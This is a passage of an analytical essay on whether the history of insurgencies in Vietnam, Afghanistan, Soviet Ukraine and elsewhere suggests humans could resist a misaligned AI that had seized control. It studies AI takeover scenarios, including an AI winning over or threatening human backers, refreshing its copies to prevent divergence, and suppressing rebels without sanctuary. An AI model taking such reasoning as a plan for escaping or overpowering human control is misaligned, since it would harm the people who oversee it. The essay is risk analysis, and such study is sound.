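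But the Americans' aim was a friendly government that would survive without them, and it is much less clear that total war would have produced one. SIGAR describes the twenty-year mission as an effort "to build a stable, democratic Afghanistan". Arie Perliger (2021), a professor of security studies, argues in *Why did a military superpower fail in Afghanistan?* that leaders who depend on foreign troops have trouble gaining popular legitimacy. He cites Lebanon, Somalia and Iraq as well as Afghanistan, and sees no reason to think a longer American stay would have helped.

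SIGAR also found that the Americans strengthened the insurgency by allying themselves with corrupt and abusive power brokers, according to The Media Line, a news agency. SIGAR's acting head, Gene Aloise, said that corruption "turned the population against the government that we were trying to build", as the Washington Examiner reported in *US-backed former Afghan government was 'a white collar criminal enterprise'*. A total effort might have made this problem worse, because it would have brought more money into the country and required more local partners.

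Total war did lead to friendly, stable governments in West Germany and Japan, but those countries had industrial economies and long experience of running a modern state, and the occupiers did not have to build one while fighting an insurgency. Afghanistan in 2001 had very little industry and very little experience of running a modern state. Perhaps a huge occupation lasting fifty years would have produced a similar government there, but nobody can say so with much confidence.

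So the counterfactual is weaker as a claim about American policy than as a claim about AI. In Afghanistan, the Americans lacked not only political will but also a good way to make Afghans support the government in Kabul. This helps the skeptics only if a hostile AI would want something similar from people, which it would not if it were content to destroy or confine them.

There is no official verdict yet on the causes of the defeat in Afghanistan. In its August 2026 interim report, the Afghanistan War Commission said it had interviewed 307 people and was still drafting. Its list of themes includes corruption, Pakistan, the tension between fighting and negotiating, and changes in American aims, so the commission is considering much more than a loss of will.

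### The dispute over Vietnam

Historians have argued about Vietnam for much longer. Mark Atwood Lawrence, in *Book Review Roundtable*, writes that most academic historians think the United States had no meaningful chance of winning, because the South Vietnamese state was too flawed and the communists could draw on vast Soviet and Chinese support. A smaller group, the revisionists, believes the United States could have won the war but lost it through bad decisions.

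The revisionists disagree about which decisions lost the war. Harry Summers, a retired army colonel, criticized civilian leaders for doing too little to mobilize the public, and the military for failing to block the flow of troops and supplies from the North. Lewis Sorley argues that American forces were fighting effectively after the Tet Offensive and that politicians then gave up. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated the Paris accords, blamed Congress for abandoning South Vietnam after the ceasefire. Mark Moyar and Max Boot point to the American role in overthrowing South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, in 1963. Boot thinks the United States should have kept supporting Diem and followed the advice of Edward Lansdale, an intelligence officer who favored winning over the population.

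Gregory Daddis, a historian reviewing Boot's book in Lawrence's roundtable, replies that this advice would not have dealt with the war Hanoi was planning. By late 1964, if not earlier, the North's leader Le Duan had committed to an outright military victory in the South. The North Vietnamese army doubled in size in early 1965. Daddis asks how better counterinsurgency in the villages could have stopped whole regiments coming down the Ho Chi Minh Trail.

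These arguments leave three explanations of the defeat: the Americans lost the will to fight, their ally in Saigon was too weak, or a conventional army beat that ally in 1975. Each has different implications for the analogy with AI.

People worried about AI takeover most need the explanation that the United States lost because its will was exhausted. If it could have won but chose to stop, an AI that never chose to stop might succeed where the United States failed. But this explanation also gives skeptics some support, because it implies that a much weaker side can win by outlasting a stronger one, provided the stronger side has something like a will that can be exhausted.

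The South Vietnamese government's weakness is relevant to AI takeover only if the AI governs through people. A human government installed by an AI might also have corrupt officials, soldiers who saw no reason to die for it, and a reputation for serving an outsider. An AI that policed people with its own machines would not depend on such a government.

If what counts is South Vietnam's defeat by a conventional army in 1975, Vietnam is barely an example of insurgency. People living under a victorious AI would have no outside army like North Vietnam's to rescue them, unless a country or rival AI had stayed out of its reach. Skeptics who accept this reading should probably cite Afghanistan instead.

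The three explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. The loss of American will explains much of why the Americans left in 1973, but not why the South Vietnamese army, which had fought for years and lost far more men than the Americans, collapsed two years later. Explaining that collapse requires the strength of the North's army and some mixture of Saigon's own failings and falling American support. The real disagreement is over whether more American will would have produced a South Vietnam able to survive alone, and most specialists doubt it.

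This is a problem for the simplest version of the reply to skeptics, that the Americans could have won whenever they liked. It is a smaller problem for Shulman, who claimed only that the Americans had military dominance and that constraints kept them from suppressing the insurgency easily.

### Having no voters and having no limits

The claim that an AI would have no voters is separate from the claim that nothing would limit it, though some people infer the second from the first. Mack and Merom disagree about how closely the two are connected.

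Voters and free speech are central to Merom's account. A ruler whose subjects have no political influence can keep escalating the violence. An AI that ruled without people's consent would be an extreme case of such a ruler. If it also used machines as soldiers, it would not depend on society for recruits, so two of Merom's three conditions for defeat would be missing.

Mack thinks the divisions come from the war being limited, and that they can appear under any kind of government. His test case was Portugal, a dictatorship fighting to keep its African colonies. Its people could not openly oppose the war, but the ruling elite was split. Younger technocrats wanted closer ties to the European Community and saw the war as an obstacle. Just after Mack finished the article, a coup overthrew the regime, and the new government dropped the claim that the colonies were part of Portugal.

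Mack's example of the opposite situation is white settlers in countries such as Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe. They held elections among themselves but had nowhere to withdraw to without losing their position. He expected them to be a more formidable enemy than a much stronger colonial power, because almost nothing would restrain their use of force. Portugal, by contrast, faced limits even without free elections. The settlers still lost power in 1980, so fighting for survival doesn't guarantee success.

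A misaligned AI that expected people to shut it down if it lost would be more like the settlers than like the United States, because it could not safely withdraw. Its war would be total, and Mack's theory would give little reason to expect it to tire. If it became so secure that people could no longer threaten it, its war would become limited, and controlling people might become a lower priority. But by then controlling them might also take very little effort.

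Some limits come from other countries rather than from voters or conscience. The United States had to consider what China would do if American troops invaded North Vietnam, since Chinese troops had fought the Americans in Korea. Mack gives another example from Indonesia, where the Dutch were fighting a nationalist movement after World War II. The United States threatened to cut off Marshall Plan aid to the Dutch unless they reached a settlement. Mack says it is impossible to generalize about such outside pressures because they depend on the circumstances of the time. They can still be decisive, and an AI that shared the world with other powers would have to take them into account.

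### What could play the part of political will in an AI

No AI has tried to rule a population, so any account of what might make one give up is speculative. At least five things might, and resistance could affect some of them more than others.

The closest parallel to Mack's guns and butter is competition for an AI's resources. An AI that wanted to build power plants or expand into space would have to divert energy, computers and robots to controlling people. Resistance could force it to divert more, and it might stop trying to control them if it could get what it wanted elsewhere. But Mack's process depends on the burden growing as the war drags on. Shulman told Patel that he expected AI-run industry to expand very rapidly, with robots helping to build more robots. Policing the same number of rebels would then take a smaller share of the AI's resources each year. Delay, which helped the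 insurgents in Vietnam, would therefore help the AI. Resisters would have to do their damage early, or destroy things that are hard to replace, such as the factories that make advanced chips.

A single AI with one set of goals would also not grow weary of war as a country does. In the United States, the people who bore the burden of the war were often not the people who had decided to fight it, and the conflict between them forced a change of policy. An AI could still conclude that the war was no longer worthwhile, but nobody would be pressing it to do so.

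An AI might face political pressure from its own copies if they disagreed among themselves. A superintelligence would probably run as a very large number of copies, which would all start with the same goals. Their goals could diverge if they had different jobs and kept learning from different experiences. A copy that managed food supplies for humans might come to see them differently from one that hunted rebels. This is a guess, and the AI would have good reasons to prevent such divergence, for example by regularly replacing old copies with fresh ones.

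Killing copies of the AI would do little to divide the rest. American casualties wore down support for the war because soldiers feared death and their families mourned them, but copies may not fear death or mourn each other. Resisters would do better to make the copies distrust each other by tampering with them or deceiving them, though this would be very hard because the copies would be smarter than the resisters.

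AIs with conflicting goals are a more promising source of limits. Shulman compares them to lions with neighboring territories. A lion that attacks a rival may be injured or killed, and even if it wins, it has removed only one of many competitors. An AI that used its strength to hold down a rebellious population could likewise fall behind the others. A rival might also arm the rebels, as the Soviet Union and China armed North Vietnam. If the AIs colluded, as Shulman assumes, this limit would not apply during the takeover. The alliance might break up once humans had lost, and people could then play the AIs off against each other. But people would be living on the battlefield, and the AI that helped them might try to rule them too.

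The closest counterpart to the governments in Saigon and Kabul would be an AI's human backers. Shulman suggests that an AI could offer technology to countries that had fallen behind, in return for places to build robots and data centers. It could also threaten individual leaders. These backers would have their own interests, and he admits that they would have reasons not to trust the AI. Resisters could try to frighten them, win them over, or offer them safety if they changed sides. If the AI needed the backers' workers and factories, it would face a version of what Merom calls instrumental dependence, because it would rely on people for the means of war and they could stop providing them.

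Of the five, this is the one ordinary insurgent methods could most plausibly wear down, but it would probably not last. Shulman points out that the better an AI can equip its allies, the fewer of them it needs, and that the Spanish in Mexico gradually subjugated their local allies too. Backers would have the most power to defect early on, while the AI still looked like a useful partner. By the time they had the best reasons to defect, they could no longer do it much harm.

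The last candidate is a set of values that forbids mass killing. Developers might fail to make an AI accept human control but succeed in making it unwilling to massacre people. Such an AI would be a milder version of Merom's imaginary society, which accepts any losses but will not hurt anyone. Insurgents who hid among civilians could exploit its scruples, as they have exploited those of democracies. But the AI would have this limit from the start, and continued resistance would not necessarily make it more reluctant.

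Resistance could even have the opposite effect, if Mack is right that moral objections weaken when survival is at stake and if an AI's values work the same way. An AI might instead have a firm prohibition on killing that held however dangerous the rebels became. But it could still disarm people, lock them up or keep them away from anything it cared about, so they would survive without regaining control.

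## How often strong powers lose to insurgents

Vietnam and Afghanistan are two wars out of several hundred. If strong powers usually lose to insurgents, skeptics about AI takeover can appeal to that pattern, and the reasons the Americans left Saigon and Kabul matter less. If strong powers usually win, the two defeats may be famous because they were unusual. The estimated rate of defeat depends heavily on the reference class, which is the set of past cases that someone considers similar enough to use in estimating how likely an outcome is.

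### Two centuries of unequal wars

The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, listed 197 wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was much stronger than the other. He measured each side's strength by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure because powerful countries have other commitments. He included a war only if the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. In 1965 the United States had about 194 million people and 2.5 million troops, while North Vietnam had about 19 million people and 256,000 troops. The ratio was roughly 50 to 1 after the halving.

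A country with only 3.2 times its enemy's population and 3.2 times its soldiers meets the threshold. The measure also leaves out wealth and technology, which matter a great deal in arguments about AI, so a newly escaped AI with no soldiers would count as the weaker side.

The stronger side failed to win 57 of the 196 wars with a recorded outcome, or 29 percent. Counting the wars in Arreguín-Toft's appendix by the year they began shows a steep rise.

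| Wars begun in | Number of wars | Stronger side failed to win | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 32 | 4 | 13% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 15 | 19% |
| 1900–1949 | 42 | 15 | 36% |
| 1950–1998 | 44 | 23 | 52% |

The 52 percent failure rate in the last row is a poor estimate of how often a superpower loses to guerrillas. Arreguín-Toft codes stalemates and unfinished wars as failures for the stronger side, so the figure doesn't show that strong powers now lose more often than they win. His list also includes ordinary wars between states. In the Six-Day War of 1967, for example, Israel counts as the weaker side, and it won with tanks and aircraft. Eight of the 23 failures since 1950 were wars that European empires fought against colonies seeking independence.

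### Matched and mismatched strategies

Arreguín-Toft accepts Mack's point that strong powers are politically vulnerable at home. But he asks why they lose more often than they used to if their vulnerability comes from the gap in power, which is as large as ever. He argues that outcomes depend on whether the two sides' strategies match.

He calls a strategy direct if it aims to destroy the enemy's ability to fight, and indirect if it aims to destroy the enemy's will. A weak country can defend itself directly with a conventional army or indirectly with guerrillas. A strong one can attack directly with its army or indirectly through what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mainly by harming civilians.

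The stronger side should win quickly if both sides use the same approach, because nothing offsets its greater power. The war should last longer if their approaches differ. For example, a conventional army seeking battle cannot find guerrillas who avoid battle, and the delay gives opposition in the army's home country time to grow.

The data fit this fairly well. The stronger side won 76 percent of the matched wars, but the weaker side won 63 percent of the mismatched ones. Mismatched wars also lasted longer, averaging 4.86 years against 2.69 for matched ones.

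Arreguín-Toft divides the American war in Vietnam into four contests. In the first, the United States bombed the North to break its will, and failed. In the second, it beat communist regular units in open battle. In the third, its conventional units did badly against guerrillas, partly because their artillery and air strikes killed civilians and drove others to the communist side. He thinks the Americans won the fourth, which included the Phoenix program, which killed or captured guerrilla leaders. In his view the United States had defeated the communists militarily by 1969, but doing so had taken longer than the public had been led to expect.

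The theory doesn't explain much of the long-term trend, though. Mismatched wars rose from about 6 percent of the total before 1850 to 22 percent after 1950, too small a change to account for the table. Even when strategies matched, the stronger side's failures rose from 2 of 30 wars begun before 1850 to 12 of 30 begun since 1950, so something else must have changed. Arreguín-Toft mentions the spread of modern small arms and the rise of nationalism as rival explanations, and Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson blame mechanized armies.

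Some of the most famous defeats also fit the theory poorly. Arreguín-Toft codes France's war in Algeria and the Soviet war in Afghanistan as matched, so the stronger side should have won both. His appendix lists the American war in Vietnam as matched too, although he calls it mismatched in the article itself. The 63 percent figure comes from only 22 wars.

In his account, delay hurts the stronger side by turning its public or its elites against the war, so the theory helps skeptics only if an AI has some counterpart to a public or elites.

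### The record of insurgencies alone

RAND, a nonprofit American research organization, has studied insurgencies separately from other wars. Its report *How Insurgencies End* (2010), by Ben Connable and Martin Libicki, covers 89 cases, most of them from an earlier list of 127. The government had won 28 and the insurgents 26. Another 19 had ended with neither side getting all it wanted, and 16 were unfinished. Governments had therefore won slightly more than half of the wars with a clear winner.

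The median insurgency lasted ten years. RAND found that the government's chances improved slightly the longer a war went on. The relationship is weak, but it counts against the common claim that insurgents win simply by surviving, and against assuming that the Taliban's patience would work for other insurgents.

Insurgents did best in poor, rural countries and rarely succeeded in urbanized, middle-income ones. They also did well against governments that were democracies in name only. Those governments won one of seven decided cases. When RAND applied its findings to the war in Afghanistan, nearly all of them favored the Taliban, so the Taliban's victory in 2021 was fairly typical of insurgencies with those advantages. Humanity as a whole would be in a different position in resisting an AI takeover, if only because more than half of all people live in cities.

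Paul, Clarke and colleagues (2013), in *Paths to Victory*, examined the 71 insurgencies that had both begun and ended since World War II. Christopher Paul summarizes the results in The Strategist's *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context* (2013). Three things were present in every government victory and never all present in a defeat:

- The government's forces were flexible and adapted.
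- The government and its own troops showed that they were committed.
- They managed to cut the insurgents' supply of money, recruits and equipment.

Every government that won became strong enough to force the insurgents to fight as guerrillas, and the quality of its troops mattered more than their number. Governments won 14 of the 28 wars in which foreign forces fought for them, about the same rate as governments that fought alone.

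*Qualitative Comparative Analysis of 30 Insurgencies, 1978-2008* (Paul, Clarke and Grill, 2012), an earlier analysis of 30 of these wars, compared each government's good practices with its bad ones. The balance between them alone separated every win from every loss, which suggests that governments often lose because they fight badly. This bears directly on the skeptics' claim that subduing a hidden enemy is very hard for anyone, however strong. However, sorting past wars is easier than predicting new ones, because researchers know the outcomes when they judge the practices.

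### The wars that are missing

According to RAND, most insurgencies fail. It cites an estimate that all the Latin American uprisings modeled on Cuba's were defeated, so completely that not even their names survived. Yet insurgents won nearly half of the decided cases in RAND's own sample, probably because datasets only include revolts that have grown into wars. Arreguín-Toft, for instance, only includes conflicts that averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, which leaves out a rebel group that the police arrest in its first week.

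The datasets count only insurgencies that had already started, so their success rates are too high to apply to a group that is only planning to rebel. This matters for the analogy because starting an insurgency might be the hardest part under an AI occupier.

Both sides also choose whether to fight. Governments tend to avoid occupations they expect to fail, so some defeats never happen. People who expect a massacre tend not to rebel, so some easy victories for the stronger side never happen either. Nobody knows which effect is larger. A superintelligence would also choose when to act, presumably better than most governments have, which is a reason to expect people to do worse against it than insurgents have done on average.

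The count also depends on when it is made, because the side that seems to be winning can later lose. The publisher's description of Arreguín-Toft's (2005) book, which expanded his article, used Afghanistan as an example of a war the United States had won in a few months. In 2006, RAND's analysts rated the Taliban as only marginally competent, just as the movement was preparing a major offensive. In Sri Lanka, by contrast, the insurgents seemed close to winning in 2002, when the government let the Tamil Tigers, who were fighting for a separate state, run part of the island. The government's army destroyed them in 2009.

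### Sanctuary and foreign arms

Outside help is one of the clearest differences between insurgents who win and those who lose. Among the insurgencies in RAND's sample that had ended, insurgents won 20 of the 42 in which they had a willing foreign host, 3 of the 10 in which the host didn't want them but couldn't remove them, and 3 of the 21 in which they had no sanctuary.

Support from a foreign government shows a similar pattern. Insurgents who had it won about twice as often as they lost, but if the sponsor withdrew completely, they lost four times for every win. Insurgents with no outside support of any kind rarely won, though RAND's figures are inconsistent. It reports three wins out of 18 in one place and only one win in another.

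In Vietnam, the communists had extensive foreign help. Between 1964 and 1975, China sent them nearly two million small arms, about 64,500 artillery pieces and mortars, and 560 tanks. At the peak in 1967, perhaps 150,000 Chinese troops were serving in North Vietnam, which freed North Vietnamese soldiers to fight elsewhere. The Soviet Union supplied aircraft, radars and 90 batteries of antiaircraft missiles. The guerrillas and the regular army could also retreat into Laos and Cambodia.

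The timing of this aid mattered as well as the amount. North Vietnam lost much equipment in a failed offensive in 1972, and China replaced it. Around the same time, the US Congress was turning against aid to Saigon. By late 1974 South Vietnam had grounded a fifth of its air force for lack of fuel and spare parts, and its artillery crews had a ration of three shells per gun.

Jeffrey Record, a former provincial adviser in Vietnam, calls the communist victory "a triumph of foreign help" in his book *Beating Goliath*, which RAND quotes. He thinks the North could not have fought the war as it did without help from China and the Soviet Union. RAND agrees, and thinks that without their help the North could at best have kept up a low-level insurgency.

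The Taliban received much less equipment, and sanctuary helped them more. After their defeat in 2001, the survivors crossed into Pakistan. Their leader, Mullah Omar, directed the war from Quetta, and they trained, recruited and rested in the tribal areas along the border. By 2006 they were strong enough to seize whole districts of southern Afghanistan. RAND thought that without Pakistan they would have lost about half of their local support, one of their main supply centers and their best recruiting grounds.

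The Greek Civil War shows what can happen when insurgents lose a foreign sanctuary. In 1948, communist guerrillas kept escaping the Greek army by retreating into Yugoslavia. In July 1949 Yugoslavia's leader, Tito, closed the border after the Greek communists sided with the Soviet Union against him, and the war was over by the end of the year. The guerrillas also lost because they had started to fight like a conventional army and the Greek army had improved.

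These comparisons probably overstate the effect of outside help, because sponsors prefer insurgents who already look likely to win. RAND warns that its findings are correlations. Arreguín-Toft also found that weaker sides with no foreign support were still three times as likely to win when the two sides' strategies were mismatched as when they matched.

Record thinks that to defeat skilled and determined insurgents, the stronger side must isolate them from outside aid and also use either systematic brutality or a combination of reform and careful force. He counts the Algerian FLN among the movements that lost for lack of outside aid. France still left Algeria, so an occupier can beat insurgents in the field by cutting them off and yet be unwilling to stay.

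### If no outside power remains

If an AI controlled the whole world, resisters would have no friendly country to retreat to and no foreign government to arm them. That would make it much easier to meet one of Paul's three conditions for a government victory, cutting the insurgents' supplies, though insurgents also get food, money and recruits from the people around them. The other two conditions are adaptability and commitment, and a superintelligence fighting for its survival would probably have both.

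Resisters might find sanctuary inside the occupied territory, which RAND thinks may be as valuable as a willing foreign host. Its example is al-Qaeda in Iraq, which shared control of Fallujah for much of 2004 and later lived in the desert and farmland of Anbar province. The group needed few weapons from abroad, because the old Iraqi army had left ammunition all over the countryside. It lost Anbar in 2007 and 2008, after local tribes turned against it and American troops moved into its rural hiding places.

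People would likewise start with a huge stock of weapons and plenty of remote land. But they could not easily replace the weapons they used or lost, and they could hide on that land only until the AI could search it thoroughly.

Insurgents without a sanctuary have sometimes won because the government's army fell apart. The scholar Bard O'Neill, whom RAND quotes, writes that such groups have to hope for "government ineptitude and demoralization in the army". This is roughly what happened in Cuba, where Fidel Castro had perhaps 300 full-time fighters in the summer of 1958 against an army of 30,000 to 40,000. After a few well-publicized defeats, soldiers and then officers began to desert or change sides, and by the end of the year the government had lost. A machine army might break down or fall to a rival AI, but it would not desert out of fear or lack of pay, so people living under one would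 have less reason to hope for a collapse like the one in Cuba.

All of this assumes a complete takeover. If an AI held only some countries, the others could shelter and arm resisters as China and Pakistan did, and the history of Vietnam and Afghanistan would be much more encouraging. Keeping some countries out of the AI's reach might therefore help resisters more than skill at guerrilla warfare.

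### Narrowing the reference class

The figures above allow a rough calculation that starts with every unequal war and then keeps only cases that look more like a global takeover. For RAND's sample, the table leaves out wars without a final result and treats the government as the strong side.

| Reference class | Number of wars | Strong side failed to win | Weak side won outright |
|---|---|---|---|
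| Unequal wars, 1800–1998 (Arreguín-Toft) | 196 | 57 (29%) | Not separated from stalemates |
| Unequal wars begun since 1950 (Arreguín-Toft) | 44 | 23 (52%) | Not separated from stalemates |
| Finished insurgencies (RAND) | 73 | 45 (62%) | 26 (36%) |
| Finished insurgencies without sanctuary (RAND) | 21 | 8 (38%) | 3 (14%) |
| Insurgencies in a world with no outside power | 0 | Unknown | Unknown |

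The strong side's failure rate more than doubles between the first row and the third, then falls again. A writer who stopped at the third row could accurately say that strong powers usually fail, and one who continued to the fourth could accurately say that they usually win.

The relevant success rate also depends on what counts as success. If people have to regain control of their future, the rate for insurgents without sanctuary is 14 percent. If forcing the AI to negotiate would be enough, the rate is 38 percent, which includes the five of those 21 wars that ended in a mixed result. But settlements with human governments may be a poor guide, since an AI that kept growing stronger would have less and less reason to honor a settlement.

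The estimates become less reliable as the class includes fewer wars. If the 21 wars were a random sample, three victories would be compatible with a true rate from about 3 to 36 percent. They are not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger. Reclassifying the outcome of one disputed war would move the estimate by about five percentage points.

A skeptic could also argue that the best comparison may be with governments that relied on foreign troops, since an AI would be an outsider ruling people unlike itself. RAND counts 17 finished wars of this kind. The government won four of them, a failure rate of 76 percent, though Paul and colleagues, using a different set of wars, put the rate at 50 percent.

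Whether foreign troops are the better comparison for an AI depends on why they do badly. The comparison applies if they fail because local people resent outsiders, but if they fail because they can go home, it doesn't apply to an AI with nowhere safe to withdraw to. In a complete takeover, having nowhere to withdraw to seems more relevant than local resentment, because it follows directly from the scenario.

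The last row of the table has no cases. Even the insurgents who fought without help lived in a world with other governments, which could put pressure on the occupier or threaten it elsewhere. None of them faced an enemy much more intelligent than themselves. Both differences would make it harder for people to win, so 14 percent is probably too high for an insurgency against a superintelligence that controlled the whole world, though how much too high is a matter of judgment.

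## Whether an occupier without voters or restraint wins

If the United States lost its wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan because of its voters and its restraint, occupiers with neither should usually win. We can test this against history, since dictatorships have fought many insurgencies, some of them with extreme brutality. The two factors need separate tests, though, because elected governments have sometimes been brutal and dictators have sometimes held back.

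### The Soviet war in Afghanistan

The Soviet war in Afghanistan is the hardest case for the prediction. In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded to rescue a communist government that was losing to rebels. Its troops killed the president, installed a more obedient one, and spent nine years fighting the mujahideen, who were loosely allied Islamic guerrilla groups.

Soviet leaders did not have to win elections, and for most of the war their newspapers reported little of the fighting. Soviet forces also showed little of the restraint that Shulman attributes to the Americans. Aircraft bombed villages in rebel areas, and soldiers destroyed crops, livestock and irrigation channels so that guerrillas could not live there. More than five million Afghans, about a third of the prewar population, fled to Pakistan and Iran. Estimates of the number of Afghans killed vary widely, but many are around one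 million. About 15,000 Soviet soldiers died, roughly six times as many as the Americans later lost there.

None of this ended the insurgency. Emptying a valley deprived the guerrillas of food and shelter, but many of the people who lived there fled to Pakistan, where the Soviet army would not follow in force. The mujahideen recruited from the refugee camps there, and the United States, Saudi Arabia and China sent them weapons through Pakistan.

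Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, called the war in Afghanistan a "bleeding wound" the next year and decided to get out. He wanted money and attention for reform at home, and the war stood in the way of better relations with the United States and China. The last Soviet troops left in February 1989.

Defenders of the political explanation can fairly reply that the Soviet withdrawal was still a choice. The Soviet Union had more than four million people in its armed forces and only a small part of them in Afghanistan. It was fighting a limited war, and under Mack's theory any kind of government can tire of a limited war. But the case rules out the simplest version of the explanation, in which only voters and scruples stop a strong power from holding a country.

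The Soviet-backed government in Kabul survived longer than many observers expected. It lasted 38 months after the Soviet withdrawal, over a year longer than South Vietnam lasted after the American one. Its army beat back a rebel assault on Jalalabad in 1989, and President Najibullah paid local militias to fight for him. But both the army and the militias depended on Soviet fuel, food, weapons and cash. The aid stopped when the Soviet Union collapsed at the end of 1991. A powerful militia commander changed sides, and the government fell in April 1992. In nine years of devastating war, the Soviets had not created a government that could survive without outside help.

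### Insurgencies that brutal governments defeated

Forty years earlier, the Soviet Union had defeated insurgents in western Ukraine and the Baltic states. Nationalist guerrillas took to the forests there when the Red Army drove out the Germans in 1944. The Ukrainian Insurgent Army and Lithuania's "forest brothers" each had tens of thousands of fighters at their peak. By the early 1950s, only scattered survivors were left.

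According to a Communist Party resolution of May 1953, the Soviet authorities had killed more than 153,000 people in western Ukraine since 1944, arrested another 134,000 and deported 203,000. In March 1949 they deported more than 90,000 people from Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in a few days, most of them women and children.

But the Soviets also did a lot of patient police work. They recruited informers in the villages, offered amnesties to fighters who surrendered, and sent captured guerrillas back into the forest in fake rebel units. They armed local men against the insurgents. Collectivization put the harvest under state control, which made it harder for farmers to feed anyone in hiding. Across the border, communist Poland deported about 140,000 Ukrainians from its southeast in 1947, so Ukrainian insurgents could not count on a friendly population there either. Western intelligence services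 sent in some agents by sea and air, but the Soviets caught most of them.

The comparison with Afghanistan is useful because the Soviet Union fought both wars. It had no free elections in either period and little concern for civilians in either place, so these factors can't explain why it won in the 1940s but withdrew from Afghanistan. The insurgents of the 1940s had almost no outside help, the Soviet Union had annexed the land and intended to stay, and Stalin was more ruthless than Gorbachev. Two wars are too few to separate these causes, but the difference in outside help is very large.

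Soviet control of the two regions lasted about four decades after the guerrillas' defeat. It ended in 1991, mostly through peaceful movements that took advantage of a weakening government in Moscow.

Sri Lanka's victory over the Tamil Tigers in 2009 is harder to fit into the political explanation, because Sri Lanka held competitive elections. In the last months of the war, the army shelled areas where it had told civilians to gather. A United Nations panel later said that as many as 40,000 civilians might have died then. Voters still reelected President Mahinda Rajapaksa easily in January 2010. His support was strongest among the Sinhalese majority, who had lived with the Tigers' bombings for decades.

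The government had advantages besides brutality. A Tiger commander in the east broke with the movement in 2004, taking thousands of fighters with him, and his faction later helped the government. The navy sank the large ships that brought the Tigers' weapons, and the army recruited tens of thousands of new soldiers. The Tigers were also defending territory by then, which gave the army fixed positions to attack.

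India had earlier fought the Tamil Tigers and failed to defeat them. It sent a peacekeeping force to Sri Lanka in 1987, was soon at war with the Tigers, lost about 1,200 soldiers and withdrew in 1990. India was far stronger than Sri Lanka but had much less at stake, since the Sri Lankan army was fighting in its own country and could not withdraw as India did. This fits Mack's theory well.

### Do dictatorships win more often?

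Individual cases can't settle whether voters make a difference on average. Lyall (2010) points out in *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?* that most of the research blaming voters for defeats examined only democracies, so it could not show whether dictatorships do any better.

He therefore compared the two, using insurgencies from 1800 to 2005. Democracies and dictatorships tend to fight different kinds of wars, so a simple comparison of success rates would mislead. Democracies might do worse, for example, only because they fight overseas more often. To account for this, he used matching, pairing each war that a democracy fought with one that a dictatorship fought in similar circumstances. After matching, he found no relationship between democracy and either defeat or the length of the war.

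RAND's data also suggest that autocracies win about as often as democracies. An article in War on the Rocks reports that autocracies won 16 of the 40 insurgencies they faced in RAND's sample and lost 12. The sample's other governments, presumably democracies, won 11 and lost 8. This leaves out seven decided wars fought by governments that were democracies in name only. Autocracies would then have won 57 percent of their decided wars and democracies 58 percent. But many of these governments were fighting rebels at home, so the figures are only weak evidence about foreign occupiers.

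These results are a serious problem for Merom, who expects states without democratic politics to lose small wars much less often. Freedom from voters could still be an advantage, but one that dictatorships' other weaknesses cancel out. The War on the Rocks article lists corruption, poor military learning and an inability to use much of their military power. Dictators often fear their generals, for instance, and keep good troops near the capital. An AI commanding machines might have no such fear, and could then benefit from having no voters without the usual drawbacks of dictatorship, a combination with no historical precedent.

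### Why killing the wrong people creates rebels

People often don't obey whoever frightens them most, and Stathis Kalyvas (2006) explains why in *A Theory of Irregular War I* and the chapters that follow it. He separates what people prefer from what they do, which depends heavily on what they think will keep them alive. Villagers may therefore report a rebel's hiding place to an occupier they hate, or feed rebels they hate.

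An occupier's threats discourage villagers from helping the rebels only if those who help are clearly more likely to be killed by the occupier than those who stay out of the war. Selective violence, which is aimed at particular people for what they did, raises the risk for those who help and leaves it low for those who stay out. Indiscriminate violence strikes whole groups or places. Bombing a whole village, for example, raises the risk for both by about the same amount, so a villager gains nothing by staying out.

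Joining the rebels may even offer some protection, because rebels have weapons, lookouts and hiding places, while civilians are easier to find and kill. If it does, *h* falls below *s*, and the occupier has given people a reason to join. Anger and the wish for revenge add to this effect, but the argument doesn't depend on them.

Occupiers would therefore do better to be selective, but they have to know whom to punish. In Kalyvas's theory this knowledge comes mostly from local people who inform on their neighbors. Rebels kill informers, so people inform only where the occupier can protect them. An army that doesn't yet control an area therefore has trouble getting the information it needs to gain control.

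Kalyvas uses this to predict where each kind of violence will occur. An army that fully controls a village has little need to kill there. Where the army is stronger but the rebels still have some presence, informers come forward and selective violence is common. Where the two sides are evenly matched, almost nobody dares to inform, so he predicts surprisingly little selective violence. Where the rebels rule, the army has no informers and is most tempted to shell or bomb the whole village.

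He also explains that armies keep using this method, even though it often backfires, because finding individual rebels takes more time, money and trained people than firing artillery at a village.

The theory assumes that people believe they will be safe if they obey. It also assumes that an occupier must get its information from people who fear for their lives, but an occupier that could gather it with machines might not need them.

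### Bombing in Vietnam

Researchers have tested this theory with the US military's unusually detailed records from Vietnam, which include a log of its air strikes and its grades for each hamlet. The main difficulty is that the bombing was not random. Hamlets under full communist control were hit by about ten times as many strikes as those under full government control, so bombed hamlets would tend to stay communist even if the bombs had no effect.

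In *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011) examined more than 10,000 hamlets from July to December 1969. They counted a hamlet as bombed if a strike hit within two kilometers of its center, and compared hamlets that started at the same level of control. Among hamlets that the Viet Cong fully controlled in July, 74 percent of those bombed in September were still under full Viet Cong control in December, compared with 51 percent of those not bombed.

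After they adjusted for wealth, terrain, distance from the border and the situation in the surrounding district, ten strikes made a hamlet that the Viet Cong fully controlled about 12 percentage points more likely to stay that way. Matching bombed hamlets with similar unbombed ones gave the same general result, and so did a statistical method that used earlier levels of control to predict where the bombs would fall.

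Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, doubt that last method, because a hamlet's earlier level of control probably affects its later control regardless of bombing. They used a rounding rule that came closer to an experiment. A computer combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score between 1 and 5, then rounded the score to a whole number before printing it. Planners used the printed grade as one guide to where to bomb. Two hamlets with scores of 2.49 and 2.51 were nearly identical, but the first was printed as a 2 and the second as a 3, so the first was more likely to be bombed.

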